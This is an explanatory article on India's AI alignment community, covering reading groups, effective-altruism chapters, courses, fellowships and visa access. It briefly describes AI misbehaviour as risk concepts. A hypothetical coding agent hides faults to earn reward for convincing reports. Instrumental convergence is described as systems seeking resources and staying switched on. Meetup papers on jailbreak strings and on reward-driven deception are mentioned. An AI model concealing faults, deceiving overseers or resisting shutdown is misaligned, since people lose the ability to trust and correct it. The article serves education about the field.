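# The AI alignment community in India: student groups, fellowships and researchers

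## What the alignment community in India is and how it formed

The AI alignment community in India is a small, loosely connected set of students, engineers, researchers and organisers who want advanced AI systems to do what people intend. They meet through reading groups, short courses, retreats and local chapters of the effective altruism movement, and those who find paid research work often do it for organisations abroad. *Reflections from Ooty retreat 2.0*, the organisers' account of a week-long gathering in a southern hill town in June 2025, calls the community "small but growing". Nearly all the public evidence about the community comes from people who run its programmes.

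AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. Alignment can fail in two ways. First, developers have to turn what they want into something a computer can score, and the score may only approximate their intent. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the curriculum of an American student reading group, classifies this gap between intended and operationalised goals under "outer alignment". Second, even if the score is accurate, the system may learn a different goal that produces the same good behaviour during training but different behaviour later. Researchers call this a failure of inner alignment.

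Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes very large-scale harm through misuse, loss of human control or concentration of power. Alignment bears most directly on loss of control, since a well-aligned system could still help a malicious user. Participants at the Ooty retreat worried more about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI takes on economic and political functions, without any sudden takeover.

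Organisers in India often use the term "AI safety", which is looser than "alignment". AISCF IIT Delhi's *IIT Delhi AI Safety Careers Fellowship* (2023), a student course, defined the field by two questions: how to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and how to avoid catastrophic failures while building it.

### How alignment differs from responsible AI

Responsible AI, the more common framing in Indian universities and policy, is work on fairness, bias, privacy, transparency and reliability in AI systems already in use. Two hypothetical cases illustrate how the alignment community's work differs.

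Suppose a bank trains a model on twenty years of its own loan decisions. Its officers used to turn down applicants from certain neighbourhoods, and the model reproduces the pattern. This harms people now. The model gives the same answers whether or not anyone is checking, so an outside auditor can find the problem by comparing approval rates for groups with similar repayment records. The auditor shows the bank the gap, and the bank retrains the model or stops using it.

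Suppose a software company gives an AI agent the job of maintaining its code, and staff reward the agent in training whenever its reports look good. An agent that can predict what the reviewers will check may earn the reward by concealing a fault rather than repairing it. Auditing the reports then helps little, because the agent was trained to make them convincing. Alignment researchers try to give reviewers a way to supervise work they cannot fully follow, through interpretability (working out what a model computes internally) and scalable oversight (methods that let people supervise systems more capable than themselves). AISCF IIT Delhi gave three of its seven syllabus weeks to these two subjects.

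The two groups differ mostly in the kind of failure they prepare for, but their work overlaps. The lending model is arguably an outer alignment failure too, since the bank wanted it to predict repayment but trained it to imitate loan officers. The *Safe AI* project list of the Centre for Responsible AI, at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras, includes work on fairness and on whether language models are ready for Indian law. It also includes work on human supervision of reinforcement learning (training by reward), which an alignment researcher would find familiar.

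They also differ greatly in institutional backing. In September 2024 the AI Alliance (2024), an international body that promotes "safe and responsible AI", announced seven new Indian members, including the software firm Infosys, the model developer Sarvam AI and another of the national technology institutes. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, counts thirteen AI safety projects that the Indian government supports under the "Safe & Trusted" part of its national AI programme. The alignment community, by contrast, has student courses, a few small organisations and a calendar of events.

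The alignment community is easy to confuse with other AI work in India because they share vocabulary. Pandey, Agarwal and Aditya's *AI safety mixer (AI Impact Summit, India)* invited people interested in "AI safety ++" to a gathering in Delhi in February 2026, and listed responsible AI and AI alignment as separate items under that heading. The word "fellowship" is also ambiguous. Sonika's *What is IndiaAI Fellowship?* describes a government scheme for 2026–27 that pays students up to 2 lakh rupees (200,000) for a project in AI or a related subject, and applicants don't need to know anything about alignment.

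### The link with effective altruism

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement to find and act on the most effective ways of doing good. The founders of the Centre for Effective Altruism coined the term in 2011 while setting up their umbrella organisation, according to the centre's *Our history* page. People in the movement compare causes by how much harm is at stake and how few others are working on them, and catastrophic AI risk ranks high on both counts if one accepts that the risk is real. Many alignment groups around the world began inside EA for this reason.

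EA in India covers much more than AI. EA India Talks' *EA India Virtual* (2026), an online event in May, had four themes: AI safety, health and development, animal welfare, and the funding and community structures behind all three. Interest does lean towards AI, at least among the keenest members. Before their December 2025 conference, the organisers asked people which topics they wanted on the programme, and AI safety and governance came first with 58.3%, according to *Inside EA India*. The survey drew 60 responses through EA's own channels, so it is weak evidence about anyone outside them. The same organisers estimate that India has about 25 active EA organisations across all causes.

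Some people join through the rationality community, which grew up around LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI. The Ooty organisers, who publish their reports there, write of an "AI safety and rationality community".

### From first contact to research

People hear about AI alignment, perhaps through a friend or a conference, and join a reading group or an introductory course. Some are then selected for a research fellowship, a fixed-length programme in which they work on a project under a mentor, often with a stipend. Those who continue do research in India, work remotely for an organisation abroad, or emigrate.

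AI Safety India set out almost this sequence in a funding request on Manifund, a website where projects post requests and donors fund them publicly. It planned a beginners' course, then an in-person research fellowship modelled on programmes abroad, then help with writing and submitting a paper. The request covered only the course.

People can move through these steps in more than one direction. One research manager at Axiom Futures, an India-based training programme, graduated in computer science from the Indian Institute of Technology in Bombay in 2022. He then worked as an alignment research engineer at FAR AI, an American research organisation, while helping to run Axiom's fellowship for people at the stage he had recently left. The community also extends beyond India. *Launching applications for AI Safety Careers Course India* (2024), Axiom's call for applicants to its online course,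 addressed Indian citizens and Indians living, studying and working abroad.

Many people drop out between steps. *What 300 conversations taught us about community building in India*, by the INI Team, draws on more than 300 one-to-one conversations, mostly with people aged 18 to 35. The team says motivated people leave because months pass without visible progress while friends in ordinary jobs advance and earn. Many of those they met also expect to support parents or younger siblings. The team adds that Indian applicants lose opportunities for lack of research training.

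The conference survey supports this. Of 55 people who answered a question about barriers, 30 named the lack of jobs, fellowships and other openings relevant to India, and 26 named the lack of funding circles (groups of donors who give together). These answers cover EA as a whole, and people hoping to work on animal welfare may face different obstacles from those hoping to work on interpretability. The INI Team advises recruiters to be honest about how unclear the career path is before anyone starts on it.

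### The IITs, Bengaluru and Delhi

The Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) are public universities of engineering and science that admit most of their undergraduates through a national entrance exam. Competition for places is severe, so organisers who want mathematically strong students go there first and find them already selected and living on one campus. Each IIT is named after its city or region. IIT Delhi and IIIT Delhi (the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology) are different institutions, and both are part of this history.

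Bengaluru (Bangalore) is the centre of India's software industry, and many engineers there have savings and some free evenings. The city also has one of the country's longest-running EA groups, which has held meetups since 2017, according to *Join us at EAGxIndia 2024 in Bengaluru on 19-20 October 2024* (2024). Axiom Futures found housing and desks for its fellows there.

Delhi has the national government and a cluster of universities, and may also have more of the community's members. *EAGxIndia 2025* (2025), a forum post, questioned holding a conference in the city's winter smog. The organising team replied that a large majority of attendees at the two previous conferences had come from the Delhi area, although neither took place there. Nearly a third of the first conference's attendees came from abroad, so the team presumably meant a majority of the Indian attendees.

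Activity elsewhere is thinner. Comments in the 2025 survey describe Bengaluru and Hyderabad as moderately active hubs, with no sense of a national community.

### How the community formed

Effective altruism (EA) groups came first, and the earliest firm date is 2017, when the Bengaluru meetups began. EA IIIT Delhi, a student chapter, says its founder, Prabhat Soni, organised the first EA fellowship in India, at IIIT Delhi, and used to co-organise EA India, the national group. The chapter gives no year for either, and it is unclear when EA India was founded. Soni also researched the governance of autonomous weapons, an early sign of interest in AI risk. The INI Team worked full time on EA community building from February 2022 to January 2023.

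By then, funders abroad had begun to look for talent in India. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, recommended $1,889,027 over two years for the 2022 cohort of its Century Fellowship, which supports people early in their careers who want to work on problems that could shape the long-term future. One fellow, Ashley Lin, worked on finding and training talented people around the world, with a focus on India and China. The Atlas Fellowship, a scholarship and summer programme for secondary-school students that she had co-founded, paid for her place, so the total excludes her funding and should not be counted as spending on India. Her remit was broader than alignment, and Open Philanthropy's announcement reports no results from her work on India.

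The effective altruism movement held its first conference in India in January 2023, according to *Celebrating EAGxLatAm and EAGxIndia*. Local organisers run these regional EAGx conferences with money and support from the Centre for Effective Altruism. EA Global's *EAGxIndia 2023* announcement referred to "the young stage of the community" and aimed for nearly 300 people in Jaipur. The organisers later counted 163 attendees, 70% of them from India. They also report that several attendees changed careers as a direct result, but don't give a number or say how many went into AI.

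The first programme at IIT Delhi aimed at careers in AI safety followed in August 2023, with advice from BlueDot Impact, a British organisation that designs AI safety courses. Students already had EA fellowships, but this programme focused on alignment.

Axiom Futures, whose parent was Impact Academy, launched its fellowship in June 2024. Impact Academy had also brought a general programme for altruistic entrepreneurs, researchers and organisers to India, according to an undated invitation from EA Bangalore. The first alignment retreat in Ooty also took place in June 2024, according to *Invitation to an IRL retreat on AI x-risks* (2025). EAGxIndia moved to Bengaluru that October.

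AI Safety India, which Raj founded, opened applications for its first course in April 2025 with *Fundamentals of Safe AI (Phase 1)* (2025). EAGxIndia took place in New Delhi that December. EA Global's *EAGxIndia 2025* (2025) page listed an expected attendance of 300, and the conference app recorded more than a thousand one-to-one meetings. Alignment now also has its own national organiser, Prasad, who coordinates the field's growth in India on a Community Building Grant. The Centre for Effective Altruism uses these grants to pay people to organise national and city groups.

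The AI Impact Summit brought governments and companies to Delhi in February 2026, and the community arranged its own events around it. Beforehand, BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety and Governance Virtual Event* brought organisations and researchers together online to compare their work in India. After the summit, new groups appeared beyond the two main cities. Acharya's *SAGA* announced a safety and alignment group in Ahmedabad, in the western state of Gujarat, in about June 2026. That year Bengaluru also hosted a site of the *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, a research competition supported by the American philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, whose best teams might go on to a further fellowship.

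EA Global's *EAGxIndia 2026* (2026) lists the fourth conference for 19 and 20 September 2026, again in Delhi. The organisers added an "Opportunity Fair" on the second day, where attendees could meet employers, funders and fellowship programmes. Respondents to the previous year's survey had said they could not find openings of this kind.

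## Reading groups, student societies and effective-altruism chapters

An alignment reading group usually starts when one or two students who came across the subject elsewhere persuade others to read about it with them. A group needs only a room, a reading list and someone willing to organise the next meeting, so it is easy to start, but it can also stop easily. At IIT Delhi, students have organised alignment reading under three names since 2023, and only the newest group shows signs of still running.

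### How members find a group

Campus talks are one way students enter the AI alignment community. *AI Safety*, the slides for a talk Prasad gave as a doctoral student at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bengaluru, begins with effective altruism. He asked listeners to picture a boy called Arun whose brother is dying of malaria, then told them that 55 children die of the disease every hour. He argued that people's sympathy doesn't grow with the number of victims, so it is a poor guide to where help would do the most good. He then moved to longtermism, which asks how people alive now can make the very long-term future go well, and then to AI.

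The AI part drew on two standard arguments. The orthogonality thesis is that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, so intelligence alone won't make it benevolent. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and staying switched on. Prasad concluded that alignment deserves attention even from people who think disaster unlikely, because the stakes are so high. A sceptical student may well reject this conclusion, since it means acting on a small probability of a very large harm.

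The talk ended by advising the audience to argue with its ideas, spend a month learning, and ask 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, for guidance. The final slide linked to a feedback form, with a free book for anyone who completed it, and to a calendar for booking a one-to-one call. Both gave organisers a way to follow up with attendees.

In 2024 Prasad spoke at IIT Delhi and IIIT Delhi about the risks from increasingly general AI and about training programmes students could apply to. He gave out 101 copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan-fiction novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment. Prasad hoped readers would come back for more copies and pass them to friends, but fewer did than he expected. He closed the project in about spring 2025, writing that a few people loved the book but that the approach "does not scale easily". The project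 had worked better at elite universities and at events for people already close to the subject. His report does not include the number of readers who later joined a group.

### What happens in a session

Organisers usually use an existing syllabus. Effective altruism chapters run an eight-week introduction to the movement that covers AI as one of several causes. Alignment groups tend to use BlueDot Impact's course or pick individual papers.

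According to its recruiting page, EA IIITD's *Get Involved*, the chapter at IIIT Delhi offered the eight-week introduction in cohorts of four or five students with one facilitator. Members read for an hour or two beforehand and talked for an hour. In some semesters they could take the programme for course credit through PhiloSoc, the institute's philosophy club, an unusual incentive for such a group. The chapter also held "Reading Hours", which EA IIITD's *Effective Altruism IIITD* advertised as an hour of shared reading and discussion with no course attached.

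The discussions are longer at the National Institute of Technology (NIT) in Agartala, in the north-eastern state of Tripura. EA NITA's *Registration Form* for its 2026 introductory fellowship, a reading course, asked students to commit to 90 minutes a week plus readings. The chapter also promised social events and individual advice.

An organiser's main choice is how much reading to set. If members read at home, they can spend the whole meeting on discussion, but busy students who have fallen behind may stay away. Reading during the meeting avoids this problem but leaves less time to talk. Students at IIT Delhi have tried both approaches.

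### IIT Delhi

The first alignment programme at IIT Delhi grew out of an effective altruism group. According to *Tanish Rai*, a profile on the website of the start-up network eChai Ventures, Rai raised 500,000 rupees to expand effective altruism at the institute, and the group "later pivoted" to AI safety. The money came from Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of the movement's organisations. Rai graduated in 2024 and shares a first name with one of the three contacts for the 2023 AI Safety Careers Fellowship, so the profile very probably refers to the group that ran the fellowship.

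AISCF IIT Delhi planned the 2023 fellowship for 24 to 30 students and opened it to anyone at the institute, from first-year undergraduates to doctoral students. It was free and met in person on campus. The organisers divided applicants into three groups of eight to ten according to their background in machine learning: research experience, introductory knowledge, and little or no knowledge. This spared beginners discussions of training methods they had never used, but the organisers had to find facilitators for three sets of discussions every week.

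Members received printed and electronic copies of the readings a week ahead, and each week's readings took three to four hours. The syllabus ran for seven weeks after an opening session. It began with artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can do), then covered badly specified rewards, goal misgeneralisation (a failure of inner alignment), oversight and interpretability. For the last week, the organisers offered either agent foundations, the mathematical study of what a goal-directed system is, or AI governance, together with a session on careers. The syllabus did not include effective altruism.

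The organisers also promised hackathons, career advice, dinners and guest lectures by researchers from universities such as Berkeley and Stanford, and planned breaks for exams. AISCF IIT Delhi has published no figures for how many students enrolled, finished or went on to work in alignment. The start moved from 16 to 19 August, and the group kept taking applications after the deadline without guaranteeing to consider them, so recruitment may have run late.

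The later reading meetups were much less demanding. At *IIT Delhi AI Safety Reading Meetup #2*, held in the Student Activity Center, members read a paper in silence for 45 minutes, then spent another 45 minutes on questions they had chosen by vote. They also voted on which paper to read. The options were papers on tracing the circuits inside image-recognition networks, on strings of text that make chatbots ignore their safety training, and on supervising a strong system by splitting its task into parts that weaker judges can handle. The host limited the meeting to IIT Delhi students and gave priority to those with machine learning experience.

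An earlier meetup had four recorded attendees, and *IIT Delhi AI Safety Reading Meetup #3* had eight. For the third meetup, the host chose the paper himself, an overview of how systems trained like today's models might learn to deceive people for reward, and dropped the notice about priority for experienced students. The event pages carry no dates, but both meetups had taken place by May 2025. The attendance figures probably count registrations, so fewer people may have come. Even if all eight came, the larger meetup was about the size of one of the three discussion groups planned in 2023.

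Little connects the two efforts beyond the campus and the subject. None of the three contacts from 2023 is listed as a meetup host, and the meetup announcements don't mention the fellowship. Prasad's 2024 talk came between the two efforts and could have interested someone in starting again, but that is a guess. Most likely, a second set of students started from scratch after the first had left.

Neither effort seems to have survived in its original form. In May 2026 the latest intake advertised on the fellowship's page was August 2023, and there is no public record of a meetup after the third. A possible successor is an "AI Safety Club" at IIT Delhi. Raj, a computer science student there who shares a surname with the founder of AI Safety India, lists himself as a founding member from 2025 to the present and describes the club as a student research group on alignment, interpretability and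 evaluation. The club may have grown out of the meetups, since the dates fit, but his CV is the only evidence that it exists.

### Groups on other campuses

There is less information about other campuses. Alignment Ecosystem Development's *Communities*, a volunteer-run international directory, had four Indian entries in May 2026: AI Safety India, a student group at NIT Agartala, and two listings at the Birla Institute of Technology and Science (BITS) in Pilani that may be the same student group. The directory marks all four as active, but this is weak evidence for the campus groups, which have no website and whose entries describe no activities. IIT Delhi is missing from the directory, so a missing entry is also weak evidence that a campus has no group.

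The effective altruism chapter at NIT Agartala is better documented. In AI Safety India's funding request *Fundamentals of Safe AI*, the chapter's founder reported running two introductory courses of 20 people each and a book club that had lasted three years, with 10 to 15 active members. The chapter was still recruiting in 2026. It is unclear how many members it shares with the institute's alignment group.

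| Group | First trace | Activity | Latest trace | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIT Delhi, AI Safety Careers Fellowship | August 2023 | Eight-week reading course | No later intake on its page in May 2026 | AISCF IIT Delhi |
| IIT Delhi, reading meetups | By May 2025 | Silent reading and discussion | Third meetup, by May 2025 | *IIT Delhi AI Safety Reading Meetup #3* |
| IIT Delhi, AI Safety Club | 2025 | Student research group | "Present" on an undated CV | Raj |
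| IIIT Delhi, effective altruism chapter | Before May 2024 | Introductory course, reading hours | Page online but not updated in November 2025 | EA IIITD |
| NIT Agartala, effective altruism chapter | About 2022 | Introductory courses, book club | Applications for 2026 | EA NITA |
| NIT Agartala, AI safety group | Unknown | Unknown | "Active" in May 2026 | Alignment Ecosystem Development |
| BITS Pilani, one or two groups | Unknown | Unknown | "Active" in May 2026 | Alignment Ecosystem Development |

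IIIT Hyderabad, IISc and Ashoka University have no entry in the directory. Students there may still meet privately, and Prasad's career shows that IISc had at least one interested doctoral student. The Future of Life Institute's *Heramb Podar* profiles a student at IIT Roorkee who led the India chapter of Encode Justice, a youth organisation concerned with AI policy. He worried that advanced systems might seek power in ways their makers never intended. The chapter was national, so his work doesn't establish that Roorkee had an alignment group.

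### Alignment groups and machine-learning clubs

Many more Indian students and engineers belong to machine-learning clubs than to alignment groups. The two can look alike from outside because both meet to discuss papers, but they read different ones. At Conscious Engines' *Bangalore Paper Club*, engineers and researchers meet every few weeks to work through the mathematics of a paper on a whiteboard. One paper for its first meeting was about quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that the model needs less memory and computation. Someone could attend for a year and become a much better engineer without ever discussing what happens if a model pursues the wrong goal.

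A single event on AI safety doesn't make a general club an alignment group. Saama Connect, a technology meetup in Chennai, paired a talk on entering AI safety research with a session on reducing carbon emissions. The speaker promised to show people how to contribute without giving up their studies or day job. The talk may well have recruited someone, but the audience had no reason to expect AI safety at the next meetup.

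University teaching can come closer to the reading groups' material. IIT Kharagpur's *Course Webpage for Spring Semester, 2026* (2026) includes scalable oversight and interpretability, which were also on the 2023 reading list in Delhi. HAILS Group's *Human-Aligned Intelligent Learning Systems Group* describes a faculty laboratory at IIT Madras that works on safe and interpretable systems. The course and the laboratory have staff and a timetable, which student groups lack, and counting them as student groups would overstate the size of the organised community.

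### EA India, its chapters and the alignment coordinator

In *Types of groups*, the Centre for Effective Altruism expects national groups such as EA India to support city and university groups by advising local organisers and introducing them to one another. National groups also maintain a website and mailing list so that interested people in towns without a chapter can get in touch.

The *All Groups* directory on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, listed five Indian groups in December 2025: EA India, with an address in Mumbai, city groups in Bengaluru, Delhi and Kolkata, and the chapter at NIT Agartala. The IIIT Delhi chapter was not listed, although its website was still online. The organisers estimate that India has about 25 active effective altruism organisations, but this includes charities and other bodies, so it is consistent with a much smaller number of chapters.

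Support varies between chapters. Effective Altruism Kolkata belongs to the Centre for Effective Altruism's Organiser Support Program and invites people to discuss how best to use their time, careers and money, with particular attention to Bengal. It doesn't single out AI. The online event EA India Talks held in May 2026 was similarly broad, with a session on how the word "alignment" leads researchers to competing priorities and a talk on how dogs smell cancer before machines can.

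A student who joins a chapter for the AI discussions therefore spends much of the time on other causes. Some organisers have resolved this by specialising. The IIT Delhi group switched from effective altruism to AI safety, and the founder of the NIT Agartala chapter later started AI Safety India. These are only two cases, but they suggest that effective altruism chapters can train organisers for alignment groups even when few of their members choose AI.

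EA India also pays Prasad as its alignment coordinator, while student organisers fit the work around their degrees. He has spoken at the Delhi institutes and told students there about programmes they could apply to, and AI Safety India listed him as an adviser when it sought funding for its course. A coordinator can also put isolated organisers in touch with each other. The arrangement makes much of the national effort depend on one person.

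### Bengaluru's meetups and online coworking

Bengaluru's groups serve working adults as well as students. EA Bangalore planned to open one undated meetup with a mindfulness exercise, and to spend half an hour on introductions and 45 minutes on a guided discussion of how people's jobs and giving could fit with effective altruism. The event site shows 25 attendees, about three times as many as at the third IIT Delhi meetup. Visitors from Impact Academy came to meet people they might support.

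The Bangalore LessWrong/ACX Group has met since 2018 and holds monthly meetups, reading clubs and board-game sessions. It is named after the LessWrong forum and Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander with many of the same readers. Members are interested in science, economics and how to reason under uncertainty. The group doesn't present itself as an alignment group, but alignment surely comes up, since it is a frequent subject on LessWrong.

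Bengaluru therefore has no regular alignment reading group with a clear public record. The organisers of the Ooty retreats planned to hold small gatherings in the city after June 2025, each on a single topic, but it is unclear whether these became regular.

People can also work alongside others online. Electric Sheep, an organisation concerned with AI and animals, offers a coworking lounge on EA Gather Town, a virtual office where users move a figure around a map and talk to whoever is nearby. According to Electric Sheep's *Futurekind*, the lounge has areas for quiet work and for discussing projects, and is open to the wider effective altruism community. It does not replace a desk in Bengaluru, but it is just as easy to use from elsewhere in India, such as Agartala.

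Electric Sheep's own programme is Futurekind, a free 12-week fellowship that teaches people to use AI to protect animals. Participants spend six weeks on subjects such as decoding animal communication, two on a specialism and four on a project. The 2025 programme had 360 fellows from around the world. An Indian participant would meet people interested in the effects of AI, but would not study alignment.

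### Why groups stop

When a student group lapses, organisers and observers usually blame graduation, reliance on one organiser, the campus recruitment season and the lack of a faculty sponsor. The public record supports some of these explanations better than others, and no Indian group has published an account of its own ending.

Graduation is the explanation that fits best, although the evidence is circumstantial. At IIT Delhi, there was no fellowship intake after the year Rai graduated. The chapter at IIIT Delhi shows a similar pattern. In May 2024, EA IIITD's *People* page listed two fourth-year students and one third-year as organisers, with a former student as adviser. On a normal four-year degree, all three students would have left by mid-2025, but the page was unchanged that November. Successors may have taken over without editing the website, but a new student looking for the chapter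 would still have found the names of people who were no longer on campus.

A founder's year of study therefore matters a good deal. A second-year student has nearly three years to build a group and find a successor, while a fourth-year has a few months before exams and job applications take up their time. The book club in Agartala lasted three years, which is most of a degree.

Relying on one organiser is plausibly a problem for these groups, though the one direct confirmation comes from abroad. Alignment Ecosystem Development records that the student group in Uppsala, Sweden, became inactive because its original organiser no longer had time. The IIT Delhi meetups had one host, so they faced the same risk, though nobody has said that this ended them. AI Safety India had several volunteers and still told donors that its team was "sort of Overloaded". Sharing the work early probably helps.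 The AI safety group at Georgia Tech in the United States has co-directors, one of whom was a second-year student who could expect to stay long enough to train a successor.

Campus recruitment is large enough to disrupt a small group. IIT Delhi's *Newsletter Jan 26 Issue* (2026) reported 1,275 job offers by December 2025, with more than 1,140 students placed. Final-year students who would otherwise run a reading group have to prepare for interviews in the same months. The 2023 fellowship, which began in August and was meant to last eight weeks, excluding exam breaks, could have finished before December. But the timing is the only evidence on whether recruitment interfered, and exams are the only interruption the fellowship's organisers planned for.

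None of the Indian student groups lists a faculty sponsor, so there is no evidence on whether having one helps. A professor could book rooms and would still be there after each cohort left. But institutional ties alone don't seem to be enough, since the IIIT Delhi chapter had the philosophy club's support and could offer course credit, and its public page still went out of date.

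## Courses and fellowships that lead to full-time alignment work

A reading group can interest a student in AI alignment, but it can't offer a supervisor, a stipend or research to show an employer. Courses and fellowships try to provide these. Indian organisations have tried to run both, but most full-time fellowships now recruiting are in Britain and the United States, so whether someone in India can join one depends partly on visa rules.

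### Introductory courses

Axiom Futures planned its AI Safety Careers Course for the summer of 2024. In *Announcing open applications for the AI Safety Careers Course India 2024!*, it invited undergraduates, graduate students and young professionals to apply, and encouraged applications from school pupils who could show an interest in the subject. Applicants didn't need a technical degree, and Axiom wanted people from economics, law and public policy as well as science and engineering. It designed the course mainly for Indians but also encouraged applicants of other nationalities, especially those from poorer countries.

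The course was to last eight to ten weeks. Each week, participants would work through one module, then discuss it with their cohort in a seminar led by a facilitator. Axiom Futures expected the course to run from 10 June to 31 August, nearly twelve weeks. The extra time may have been for applied projects, which the organisers expected only some participants to attempt. The announcement does not list a price or the number of places, and it is unclear how many people finished or what they did next.

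A year later, AI Safety India's *Fundamentals of Safe AI (Phase 1 Program)* put more weight on practice, with eight weeks of study followed by two of project work. It was offered free and online from June to mid-August 2025. Applicants needed no background in AI safety, though some knowledge of Python would help with the project. They had to set aside six to ten hours a week, and more towards the end, for a total of at least 60 to 100 hours. AI Safety India said it would judge applicants on their motivation, thoughtfulness and readiness to contribute to discussions and projects.

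The syllabus covered alignment, governance and ethics, and introduced interpretability and robustness (whether a system keeps behaving well in unfamiliar or hostile conditions). Participants would do a coding exercise or small project each week alongside the theory, then spend the last two weeks on a supervised project. This order suits people who want to do research, since the fellowships abroad test whether applicants can carry out a project as well as discuss one.

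AI Safety India hoped to enrol more than 100 people in groups of five to ten, which would have required between ten and twenty groups and facilitators who could both lead a discussion and help with code. The organisers named a shortage of good applicants and facilitators as one likely cause of failure. They sought money to pay facilitators but raised none. It is unclear how many people enrolled or finished.

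AI Safety India wanted promising participants to go on to its planned research fellowship in India. It named two foreign programmes as models, the research fellowship MATS and the technical training course ARENA. There is no sign that it has started either the fellowship or the paper-writing phase that was to follow, though it may have announced them on its own channels. The volunteer directory listed AI Safety India as active in May 2026, but this is evidence only that the organisation still existed. Unless the fellowship has started, people who finish the course have to look elsewhere for supervised research.

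### From a Bengaluru fellowship to placements abroad

Axiom Futures had already run a programme roughly like the one AI Safety India had in mind, the Summer Pilot Fellowship. Advanced university students and working professionals spent two months doing full-time research on a technical alignment project. That is roughly 350 hours, several times what either introductory course required. Axiom arranged mentors from AI safety labs and research institutions and provided a stipend, housing and a shared office in Bengaluru, so fellows could leave a job or internship for the summer without paying to take part.

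The fellowship included a funded week in London, where Axiom invited people to meet its group at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office for researchers in the field. The visit presumably mattered for the fellows' careers, because they could meet people who might later hire or recommend them, and few such people work in Bengaluru.

Axiom launched the fellowship in June 2024, the month its careers course was due to start. If both ran on schedule, nobody could have finished the course in time to join the first fellowship, and it is unclear whether Axiom held a second. It is also unclear how many fellows there were. Axiom Futures profiles several people connected with the programme, including an independent alignment researcher with a doctorate in physics who planned to set up a research group, but does not say which of them were fellows.

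By the end of 2024 Axiom's parent organisation, Impact Academy, was recruiting for its Global AI Safety Fellowship, which was open to people anywhere in the world with exceptional ability in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. It would place each fellow in person with a partner organisation for three to six months. The partners it named were the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, FAR.AI, the London company Conjecture, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Fellows would receive money for salary, living expenses and research costs, along with regular mentoring and coaching calls.

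Applications closed on 31 December 2024. According to Opportunities for Africans, a website that reposts calls for applications, selection took four to six weeks and candidates had to be free for at least three months from February or March 2025. Impact Academy offered $2,000 to anyone who referred a candidate it later placed, which suggests that it valued finding the right people more than attracting many applicants.

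Impact Academy did not explain in its announcement why it moved from an Indian programme to a worldwide one, but the terms of the two fellowships suggest a reason. Axiom had to arrange mentors, housing and an office in Bengaluru, and its fellows still needed jobs when the two months ended. The worldwide fellowship placed fellows in organisations that might hire them, and Impact Academy told applicants that those who did well would have "reliable opportunities" to stay on full time. Hosts in Berkeley or London also had no particular reason to want Indian candidates, which made worldwide recruitment a natural choice for a fellowship based on placements.

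The new model depended much more on visas. Fellows could work in person only if they got a visa, and Impact Academy promised that anyone whose visa was delayed could work from shared offices at "global AI safety hubs". In its announcement, Impact Academy did not list the hubs or explain what would happen if a visa was refused.

The worldwide fellowship may have run alongside the Indian programmes rather than replaced them, since Axiom described its course and fellowship as its work for 2024–25, the same period. It is unclear what either organisation does now, or how many people Impact Academy placed or its partners hired. The most recent activity with a known date is the start of placements in early 2025, so anyone considering these programmes in October 2026 would have to ask the organisers whether they still run.

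### Joining a foreign fellowship from India

Few fellowships abroad restrict applicants by nationality, but an Indian fellow needs either a visa for the host country or the option to work from home.

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) runs in Berkeley and London. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, it takes adults of any nationality, provides American J-1 exchange visas to fellows who need them, and suggests London to people who have trouble getting an American visa. But MATS gives no visa support for London, so London is of little use to an Indian citizen who has no other right to work in Britain. The remaining option is remote participation, which MATS considers case by case, depending mainly on the mentor. The same conditions applied to the cohort that began in September 2026, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*.

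Two British programmes sponsor visas. ERA, in Cambridge, trains researchers in technical AI safety and governance, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* list no formal requirement except being 18 or older. Successful applicants for its next cohort need a passport valid until at least 26 September 2027, with one blank page for the visa. ERA allows remote participation in some cases but says the answer is "most likely no". The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London, can sponsor three-month work visas for its fellows. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* warns that applicants will have to stay for some time in the country where they apply for the visa while it is processed.

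Anthropic's fellowship is closed to most people living in India. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic required fellows to live in the United States, Britain or Canada during the programme and to have the right to work there. It did not sponsor visas for fellows, though it does for many permanent staff, so someone in Delhi could apply for a permanent job but not for the fellowship that often leads to one. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* also reports the work-authorisation requirement, so the rule appears to have continued after those cohorts.

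A remote option does not necessarily make a fellowship open to researchers in India. Anthropic accepts remote fellows, but only within the three countries. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot Safety Fellowship whose fellows may work remotely or use a workspace in Berkeley. The announcement has no rule on work authorisation and leaves the details of eligibility to the application form, so a researcher in India may have been eligible, but the announcement does not confirm it.

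The clearest route from India is SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, a remote, part-time programme that pairs aspiring researchers with mentors for three-month projects. It admits undergraduates and does not require research experience, though individual mentors may ask for particular skills. Its spring 2026 round had more than 130 projects, with mentors from organisations such as Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. *Mentor*, a 2025 notice on an effective altruism opportunities board, describes SPAR as a volunteer programme, so participants need another source of income.

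| Programme | Dates and commitment | Support | Access for an Indian citizen living in India |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, Winter 2027 | 19 January to 10 April, 40 hours a week | $19,200, housing, travel, weekday meals | Yes, with a J-1 visa for Berkeley; remotely if approved |
| ERA, Winter 2027 | 18 January to 26 March, full time | £10,000, visa, travel; fellows find their own housing | Yes, with a sponsored visa |
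| GovAI, Winter 2027 | 18 January to 9 April, full time | £12,000 salary, help with travel | Yes, with a sponsored visa |
| OpenAI, 2026–27 | 14 September to 5 February | Monthly stipend, computing support | Unclear |
| Anthropic, May and July 2026 | Four months, 40 hours a week | $3,850 a week in the US, computing costs | No, without moving and separate work authorisation |
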